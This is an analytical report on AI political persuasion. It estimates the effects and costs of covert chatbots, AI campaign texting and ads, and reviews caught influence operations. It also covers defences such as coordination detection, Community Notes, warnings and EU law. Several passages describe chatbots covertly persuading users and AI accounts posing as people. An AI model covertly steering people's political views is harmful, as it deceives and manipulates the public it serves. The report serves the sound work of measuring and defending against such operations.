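An operator who secretly controlled a popular chatbot would already have an audience, because people would use it every day. An eight-week experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski came close to this situation, but the covert chatbot could argue only when users brought up a particular economic policy. It moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation.

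The covert effect is about 9% of the open one, and there are two possible explanations. Perhaps one person in eleven discussed the policy at length and changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation, while the subject never came up for anyone else. If so, a covert chatbot would do much better on a subject that everyone asks about. Or perhaps most people got a few passing remarks that hardly changed their views. Secrecy would then limit the effect, because a chatbot that argued at length would reveal that it was trying to persuade.

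The estimate is also imprecise. If the 3,160 participants were split evenly between the three groups, chance could move the difference between two groups by up to about 0.09 SD either way, or less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The true effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but even the larger figure would be a third of the open conversation's effect.

A small shift could still involve many people. If 10 million people used the same chatbot and half of them opposed a policy, persuading 1% of the opponents would change 50,000 people's minds. But very few organisations control a chatbot with that many users, and the others have to find people and get them to listen.

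### From a million text messages to a few hundred votes

Some candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes AI agents that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of conversations a day. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) reports that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

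Most voters don't reply to campaign messages. Tadepalli cites one campaign that heard back from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted. At that rate, a campaign that texted a million voters would get 17,000 replies. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one person in 25 switched candidates, and a third of the effect lasted a month. If the same happened here, 680 of the 17,000 would switch, and about 230 would still support their new candidate a month later.

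Most of the assumptions behind this figure are generous. For the figure to hold, everyone who replies must be as attentive as the experiment's paid participants, though some will reply only to ask the campaign to stop. The messages must also not put anyone off the candidate, people who say they will switch must vote that way, and the effect must not fade further after the first month. On the other hand, a little-known candidate for Congress might have more to gain than Donald Trump or Kamala Harris did, and in Canada and Poland about one person in ten switched, according to Vanguard.

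The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters texted | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reply | 1.7% → 17,000 | 1.7% → 17,000 | 10% → 100,000 |
| Have a real conversation | 15% → 2,550 | All → 17,000 | All → 100,000 |
| Change their voting intention | 1 in 35 → 73 | 1 in 25 → 680 | 1 in 10 → 10,000 |
| Still changed after a month | One third → 24 | One third → 227 | Half → 5,000 |

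The cautious column uses the weaker of the two American chatbots, which supported Trump. It changed the vote of about one person in 35, according to Wilkins in *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds*. The pro-Harris chatbot changed the vote of one in 21. The figure of one half in the generous column comes from British experiments.

The reply rates of 10% and 15% come from KERA News' interview with Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting. He said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. Both statements could be true if each voter got several texts, or if the firm doesn't count a brief reply as a conversation. Either way, the generous column probably overstates how many people a campaign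 could talk to.

Ordinary advertisements have the advantage of not needing a reply. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign advertisements move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the effect is real, it would mean 7,000 votes for every million viewers, more than even the generous texting example.

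### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues estimated what each approach costs. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Including about five cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. In their survey experiments, about five more people in every hundred supported an immigration policy a month after a conversation about it. At that rate, winning one supporter would take 20 conversations and cost $74. The estimate fell to $53 when people were paid $1 to talk, and to $48 when they were recruited from a survey panel. Simon gives the range in the published version as $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

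The $100 figure is for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, at five cents per showing. In the experiments, campaign videos had about the same effect as the chatbot, but participants had to watch them carefully. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the videos' effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% estimate for advertisements, but assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect.

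Treating both alike reverses the result:

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | $7 | $343–$529 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

Treating them differently makes some sense, because someone who types replies to a chatbot must be paying some attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But Chen and colleagues found that their paid survey participants were more willing to engage than the people they recruited on Facebook and Instagram, so the chatbot would probably lose some of its effect outside the survey too. The claim that chatbots are cheaper is therefore weak. The paper also calls these people "votes", but the experiment measured support for a policy, and a vote for a candidate probably costs more.

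A campaign may also run out of people who are willing to talk. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade about 57,000 people. Chen and colleagues think even these estimates may be too high, because people tend to respond more to a university than to other organisations.

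### Operations that investigators have caught

Influence operations (organised, usually concealed attempts to shift opinion or behaviour) have often reached few real people. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and the operation had no detectable effect. Schroeder and colleagues reply that people at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran this operation by hand, and that AI could overcome the limits that manual work placed on its speed and cost.

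Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used its models. It rates the operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which researchers developed. OpenAI describes Category 2 as activity on multiple platforms with no evidence that real people picked up the content or shared it widely. Category 3 means there are some signs that the operation reached real audiences.

| Date of report or assessment | Operation | Rating |
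|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or below |
| January 2025 | An Iranian network | Low end of 2 |
| August 2026 | A Russian campaign promoting the "International Burke Institute" | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian "Bogus Bylines", articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian "Dark Clark", including a fake research centre | 5 |

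The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use* reports that the operations in the first report used AI to write replies to their own posts. One account in the Iranian network of January 2025 had 157 followers and followed 895 others. The operation in August 2026 promoted a self-styled expert community based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that most of its posts got few views. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

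The Russian operation reported in October 2026 was the first that OpenAI placed in Category 5, because it apparently led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Its operators set up a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

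They said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that, after a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

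This is impressive reach for an event at a Peruvian school, but weak evidence of mass persuasion. The Breakout Scale measures how far material travels, and OpenAI did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A far-right politician might have made a similar proposal without the event. AI also played a limited part, since the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors. They also asked it to find incidents they could take credit for, so their account of their success is unreliable.

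AI was more useful to the Iranian operation. From July 2025 to October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of its articles under seven false names. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that a similar operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier. But the Iranian operation's social media comments typically drew fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, many from its own accounts.

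OpenAI found that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake accounts. A new account has to attract the kind of trusting readers that an established outlet already has. The higher ratings in 2026 may therefore be due more to this choice of method than to better AI. The ratings also come from very few cases, all involving operators who used OpenAI's models and were caught.

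### Advertisements made with AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the United States used AI much more openly. By the last weekend before the November election, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 AI-made advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their supporters had spent more than $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024.

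KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* reports that over 90% of the money spent on these ads supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, won despite an ad that showed him plotting inside a Trojan horse. James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, also won, despite an ad that showed him defacing a Bible with a crayon.

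The Democratic strategist Basil Smikle told KPBS that the ads may have failed because many were absurd. A Texas voter remembered thinking they were clearly fake, but could not recall any details.

Absurd advertisements may also be easier to count. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project researchers followed news coverage, searched for AI disclaimers and watched for AI visuals themselves, and they called their total an undercount. They could easily miss an advertisement with realistic AI images and no disclaimer, so the ones they found may look cruder than the average AI-made advertisement.

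A candidate's defeat also doesn't show that an advertisement had no effect, because the candidate might have lost by more without it. Most of these were conventional attack advertisements with AI images, so even if they failed, that is weak evidence about what AI conversations or fake crowds could do.

### The sceptics' case

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages were changing many votes, the side using them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites the poor ratings in OpenAI's first report, although he wrote in November 2026, a month after the company published the Category 5 case.

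His explanation is that people who volunteer for experiments probably don't hold their views very strongly, and that on social media a chatbot has to compete with everything else on the screen. Simon agrees that attention is hard to get, but thinks changing a view someone already holds is even harder.

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. His broad definition of persuasion includes capturing attention and building relationships. He gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of influence in the world than to its victories over champion debaters in experiments. He is only moderately confident in this estimate, partly because experimenters may not get the models to perform as well as they can.

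He gives an example in which AI seems to have done better outside the laboratory. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written by GPT-4o against those written by users of a Reddit forum, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The University of Zurich's covert AI accounts later reached the 98th percentile on the forum itself. The two tests measured success differently, so the gap may not mean much. Members of that forum also post their opinions to hear objections, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The example is consistent with Tadepalli's view that attention is the main obstacle.

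### Whether an election result could reveal the effect

The midterms were a poor test of small effects. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the 227 lasting switches in the middle texting estimate would change it by 454 votes. If every voter in a race had received the texts, the margin would have moved by 0.045 percentage points. A four-point polling error is nearly 90 times as large. Even the generous estimate of 5,000 switches would move the margin by only one point, which observers could easily mistake for polling error.

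Tadepalli's comparison is therefore evidence against a large swing towards Republicans, unless something else cancelled the swing out. The comparison can't show whether AI messages moved a few votes in every thousand.

Researchers could look for smaller effects by randomly choosing which voters get the texts. But to have a four-in-five chance of detecting 227 extra votes per million, they would need two groups of about 76 million voters each, which is more people in total than usually vote in an American midterm.

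Researchers could do better by texting everyone and randomly assigning those who reply to either a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. The comparison would then exclude the 98.3% who never have a conversation. If the persuasive chatbot lastingly changed the vote of one replier in 75 (a third of one in 25), researchers would need about 22,000 repliers in each group, which would take 2.6 million texts. Santalucia's firm had sent nearly that many by July 2026. The researchers would still have to persuade repliers to answer a later survey, and those who agreed might differ from the rest. But such a trial could detect an effect that would not be visible in election results.

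### When a few votes are enough

A small effect can still decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote and one side wins by 1,000 votes. If 501 of its voters had switched, it would have lost. Persuading them at $48 to $75 each would cost between $24,000 and $38,000. Even if only 14% of the chatbot's experimental effect survived, the cost would be about $170,000 to $270,000, which many campaigns could afford.

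Finding those 501 people is harder. At the middle rate, the campaign would have to text 2.2 million people, more than twice the number who voted. Showing an advertisement like those of Chen and colleagues to all one million voters would persuade about 440 people if it had its full experimental effect, and about 60 if it had 14% of that effect. The campaign would also have to guess which race will be this close, and its opponents can use the same tools.

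Even if the effects are as small as sceptics estimate, an AI campaign could decide an election. But it would need an extremely close race and some luck, so this doesn't mean that AI campaigns could steer a country at will.

### Slow harms and unseen successes

Some harms might not show up in votes. Saifuddin Ahmed, a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that the bigger threat is a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot measure. Another expert, Chong Ja Ian, said that influence operations often try to change perceptions over years.

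Whether slow influence adds up to a large effect depends on how fast it fades. If eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by one point and none of that shift faded, a year would move it by 6.5 points. But if two thirds of the existing shift disappeared during each eight-week period, the total would never exceed 1.5 points. Kalla's experiment was too short to show which case is closer to the truth. The six-month experiment with tilted feeds found no sign of a growing effect, but it tested a different kind of influence.

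Distrust is harder to assess because it has many possible causes. In a survey reported by KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. Deepfakes may have caused this concern, but so may news reports warning about them. To show that AI is eroding trust, researchers would need to compare people who saw more fakes with similar people who saw fewer. Without such evidence, the claim that AI erodes trust is reasonable, but people could use it to explain away any failure to find an effect.

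Investigators also see only the operations they catch. Chong told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that targets may prefer not to come forward. The Iranian operation published articles for well over a year before OpenAI exposed it. OpenAI has no records to examine when an operator runs an open model on their own computers.

This is a stronger argument for small, precise operations than for mass persuasion. An operator can hide a false letter to a Peruvian school from everyone except its staff. A campaign that shifts millions of people has to reach many more, which gives journalists and researchers more chances to notice it. However, they may see the posts without recognising who is behind them.

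### How far better models would help

Models have become more persuasive since the first cost estimates. Chen and colleagues found that newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement.

An improvement of this size would add few votes in a texting campaign. A chatbot that was 50% more persuasive would raise the middle estimate from 227 lasting switches to about 340. Even one that permanently converted everyone who replied would win 17,000 votes per million texts, because only 1.7% of recipients would reply. A chatbot that was better at getting replies would raise this limit, but the experiments with paid participants didn't test that skill.

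This limit would not apply to a chatbot that people already consult. Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly rely on AI for political information and election advice, and that someone who gained control of these systems could use them for mass persuasion. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote has already raised the subject, which removes the main obstacle the covert chatbot faced in Kalla's experiment.

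## What weakens each step: platform design, public preparation and law

A manipulator using a chatbot that people already consult would not have to find an audience, but most campaigns still have to complete every step from reaching people to changing what they do. A defence can act on any of these steps, and the effects of modest defences multiply. The invented campaign persuaded 10,000 of 10 million voters. If one measure cut its audience by 15%, another halved the effect of its messages, and neither weakened the other, the campaign would persuade 4,250.

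### Detecting coordinated accounts

Platforms can reduce a campaign's reach by removing its fake accounts, but they have to find them first. Detection software usually connects accounts that share the same posts, links or hashtags at nearly the same time, then looks for tight clusters. Genuine users also form such clusters. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that viral trends and shared identities can make people act in step. Thousands of football fans may post within a minute of a goal without anyone organising them.

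Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared the timing of each pair of accounts with what chance would produce. They then searched for groups whose members were all unusually synchronised, using data on 26 known influence operations. Their best result was a median F1 score of 0.62, against 0.39 for the best of 20 earlier methods, though the two evaluations were not identical. The F1 score combines the share of an operation's accounts that a method finds with the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, so a method that got 62% on both would score 0.62. The researchers gave their method the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator would not know.

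Nearly every dataset contained unusually dense clusters, but these were not always the operation. When the researchers combined evidence from all types of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the flagged accounts belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. A dense cluster is therefore a reason to investigate accounts but weak grounds for banning them.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured how often such mistakes could affect genuine political channels. They took real messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, and added fictional AI-written campaigns. They set each detector to catch 80% of a campaign's channels. A detector that compared the meaning of posts wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels when the campaign posted heavily, but 16.6% for one of the quietest campaigns. At the higher rate, catching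 eight of ten campaign channels would mean wrongly flagging about 32 of the 195 genuine ones.

The errors were also unevenly distributed. For the quiet campaign, the detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and no Israeli ones. Another detector, which compared wording, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during a crisis. With only eight Israeli channels, these rates are rough, but both detectors tended to flag channels that relayed the same sources. A platform that acted on the results automatically could silence one political community much more than another.

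Detection is still useful because many operators are careless. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found coordinated campaigns that relied on mass retweeting and copied text. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously and submit them to public audits. They expect this to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, but not to stop them all.

### Checking that accounts belong to real people

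An operator can run a thousand accounts cheaply if each needs only an email address. If each account had to belong to a different verified person, the operator would need a thousand recruits or stolen identities.

Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity checks among the most promising defences but also describe their drawbacks. Millions of internet users have no official identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if a platform knows their names. One compromise is to let people prove they are real while posting anonymously, with occasional repeat checks to catch hijacked accounts. Even a perfect check would not stop a campaign from paying real people to post.

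### Notes that opposing groups find helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, acts on what people see by attaching corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes and other volunteers rate them. Its designers, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, wanted to publish notes that appealed to people who usually disagree. In simplified form, the software predicts each rating as:

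rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of their viewpoint. The software infers a spectrum of opinion from past ratings and places both the rater (f_u) and the note (f_n) on it. If they are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive and the predicted rating rises. The decision to publish depends mainly on i_n.

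Suppose 900 raters come from one side and 100 from the other, "helpful" counts as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0, and μ is 0.5. All 900 raters on the larger side rate the first note helpful, and nobody on the smaller side does. The note has 90% approval, but viewpoint explains every rating, so its i_n is zero. Eighty percent of each side rate the second note helpful. Viewpoint explains none of that approval, so the second note's i_n is 0.3 and it ranks higher despite having fewer helpful votes. A campaign therefore can't get a note published just by sending a crowd from one side to approve it. However, an accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it.

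Published notes seem to work well. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) compared posts with visible notes to similar posts without them. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2% and nearly doubled the odds that users would delete their posts. The effect was weaker for political posts and influential accounts. A separate analysis, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that notes reduced reposts by 46.1% in spring 2023, close to Chuai and colleagues' estimates for those months. Neither study assigned notes at random, but their agreement makes a large effect more credible.

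Notes usually appear too late to prevent most reposts. In the first 36 hours after posting, posts that received notes typically got half of their reposts within about six hours, but the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. Notes prevented only 14.9% of reposts over those 36 hours. Chuai and colleagues estimate that they would have prevented 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

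Even the 14.9% applies only to posts whose notes were published, and most notes never are. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never gathered enough ratings for a verdict. Coverage also varies by language. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that raters judged 5.83% of Polish notes helpful, against an average of 10.9% in the larger languages. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes.

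AI can write more Community Notes, but people still have to rate them. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, report that volunteers and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. They suggest reusing notes that people have already approved. Of 340 claims with helpful notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and nearly half of the matching posts were published after the note was ready. In a separate test of automatic matching, 72.6% of the notes suited the new post, so about a quarter would have been attached to posts they did not fit.

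### Ranking the whole feed by shared approval

A platform can apply the same principle to ordinary posts. In one arm of their six-month experiment, Stray and colleagues replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Polarization fell slightly, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. People in this group also spent less time on X.

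Across all five alternative feeds, people spent about 20 seconds more a day on X and 22 seconds less on Facebook, so alternative rankings need not ruin a platform's business. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD. The drop was 0.068 SD for the feed with added news, one of the two that clearly reduced polarization. Some people may have missed the posts that the news displaced, or found the news depressing.

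### Warning people in advance

Warnings may help even when a persuasive message has reached people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a short notice on 3,208 Americans. The notice said that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a chatbot that usually argued against their opinion.

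In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions, and some participants were also told which side it would argue. Pooling the results, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced changes in opinion by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

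Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the notice did not make people suspicious of everything a chatbot wrote. But the experiments did not test whether it also made them reject accurate corrections. Participants read the notice immediately before the conversation, whereas people who see it every day might soon scroll past it. Covert operators would have no reason to display a notice, so developers or platforms would have to.

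Inoculation, a more elaborate method, shows people a weakened example of a manipulative message and explains the trick, in the hope that they will recognise it later. *Social media, AI, and the rise of extremism during intergroup conflict* (Lavie-Driver and van der Linden, 2025) reviews several successes, including a game played in parts of Iraq once held by the Islamic State, in which players took the role of an extremist recruiter. In another study, inoculation helped ethnic Russians in Germany to spot misinformation about the war in Ukraine but did not change their attitudes to the war. Van der Linden is a leading advocate of inoculation, which makes his acknowledgement of this limit more persuasive.

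The protection can also fade. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of one game lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly. Without those reminders, it was no longer detectable after two months.

Researchers also disagree about what players learn. Suppose a woman correctly rejects 60 of 100 false headlines and wrongly rejects 20 of 100 true ones. After playing a game, she rejects 75 false headlines and 35 true ones. She catches more falsehoods, but only because she distrusts all headlines more, which could help a manipulator who wants people to trust nothing. In *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that the games had mostly increased this general distrust.

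### Slowing down sharing

Platforms can also ask people to consider whether something is accurate before they share it. Pennycook and Rand pooled 20 experiments with 26,863 participants in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022). These prompts reduced participants' intentions to share false headlines by 10%.

Platforms can add friction, making sharing slightly harder without judging whether the content is true. In 2020 Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, and reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. That year WhatsApp stopped people from sending heavily forwarded messages to more than one chat at a time, and reported a 70% drop in such messages. Both figures are the companies' own, and neither measures how much of the content was false.

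When a rumour is close to sustaining its own spread, for example when each share leads to 0.9 more, a 10% cut in resharing would roughly halve the expected number of sharers. Friction also delays a true flood warning as much as a false one.

### What European law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and some that exploit people's vulnerability because of age, disability, or social or economic situation. A regulator must show that the system's objective or effect was to distort behaviour materially, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. For the first group, it must also show that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision and led them to one they would not otherwise have made.

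Fraud fits this description because a victim can point to a false message and the money lost. Political influence does not fit well. If a chatbot moves a million people's opinions by one point each, it may be impossible to identify anyone who made a different decision, and lawyers could dispute whether a changed vote is a significant harm.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, Article 37 requires independent audits, and Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data, as the Centre for Future Generations explains. These duties can cover a ranking system even if every post in it is legal. But civil society groups found that platforms' first assessments played down the risks and gave no verifiable data on whether their remedies worked. Auditors check how a platform assessed its risks but do not make their own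 assessment, and researchers have been slow to get data.

In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the act, ordering X to pay €120 million. The fine was for paid blue checkmarks, which could mislead users about who was behind an account, and for poor access to advertising records and data for researchers. These faults make manipulation harder to detect, but the decision did not settle whether a politically tilted feed breaks the law.

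According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the researchers who studied AI rewriting of posts believe that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act directly addresses the subtle ways AI can influence opinion by drafting, editing or explaining posts. This seems right for the AI Act's ban, because a slightly more enthusiastic post is unlikely to cause provable harm. It is less clear for the Digital Services Act, whose duties extend to the design of a platform's service and to effects on civic debate. A regulator could argue that a built-in editing tool is part of that design, but the argument would not apply to a separate chatbot that someone uses to write a post.

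Article 50 of the AI Act also requires developers to make AI-generated content detectable by machines. This may help people find out where a text came from, but not who is behind a campaign or whether its claims are true.

### What AI developers have promised

The leading developers have disagreed about whether to include persuasion in their main safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards these trigger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying it would address the risk in other ways, including restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework that September, with a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic acknowledged the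 risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments on it, saying that researchers did not yet understand it well enough.

A threshold can require tests before release, whereas a usage rule mostly lets a company act after it catches someone breaking it. OpenAI's investigations show that enforcing usage rules can expose real operations, but not those that rely on open models. Schroeder and colleagues want leading developers to submit their models to standardised persuasion tests. A pass mark would be hard to choose because laboratory conversations can exaggerate a model's influence in ordinary life.

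### Who decides what counts as manipulation

Any of these powers could also restrict legitimate speech. In January 2025, Meta announced the end of its professional fact-checking programme. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Mark Zuckerberg presented the decision as a return to free expression but admitted that the company would catch "less bad stuff". The centre accepts that moderation has often been inconsistent, but argues that the dispute over removing posts distracts from the design choices that determine which posts spread.

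Schroeder and colleagues would avoid some of the problem by judging behaviour instead of content. A platform could then remove a thousand accounts posing as separate citizens without deciding whether their opinion of a tax was correct. This rule is easier to defend than a ban on false or frightening claims, and it would not apply to the campaign that publishes accurate but carefully selected crime reports under its own name. Enforcement would still not be neutral, because the detectors tested on Telegram wrongly flagged some political communities far more often than others.

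Schroeder and colleagues also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms and official counter-messaging to suppress dissent. Domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading material, so some of the people writing the rules would have an interest in exempting their own campaigns. Public criteria, independent audits and a right of appeal would make such abuse easier to challenge, though an appeal won after an election would do little to help a movement that lost its accounts during the campaign.
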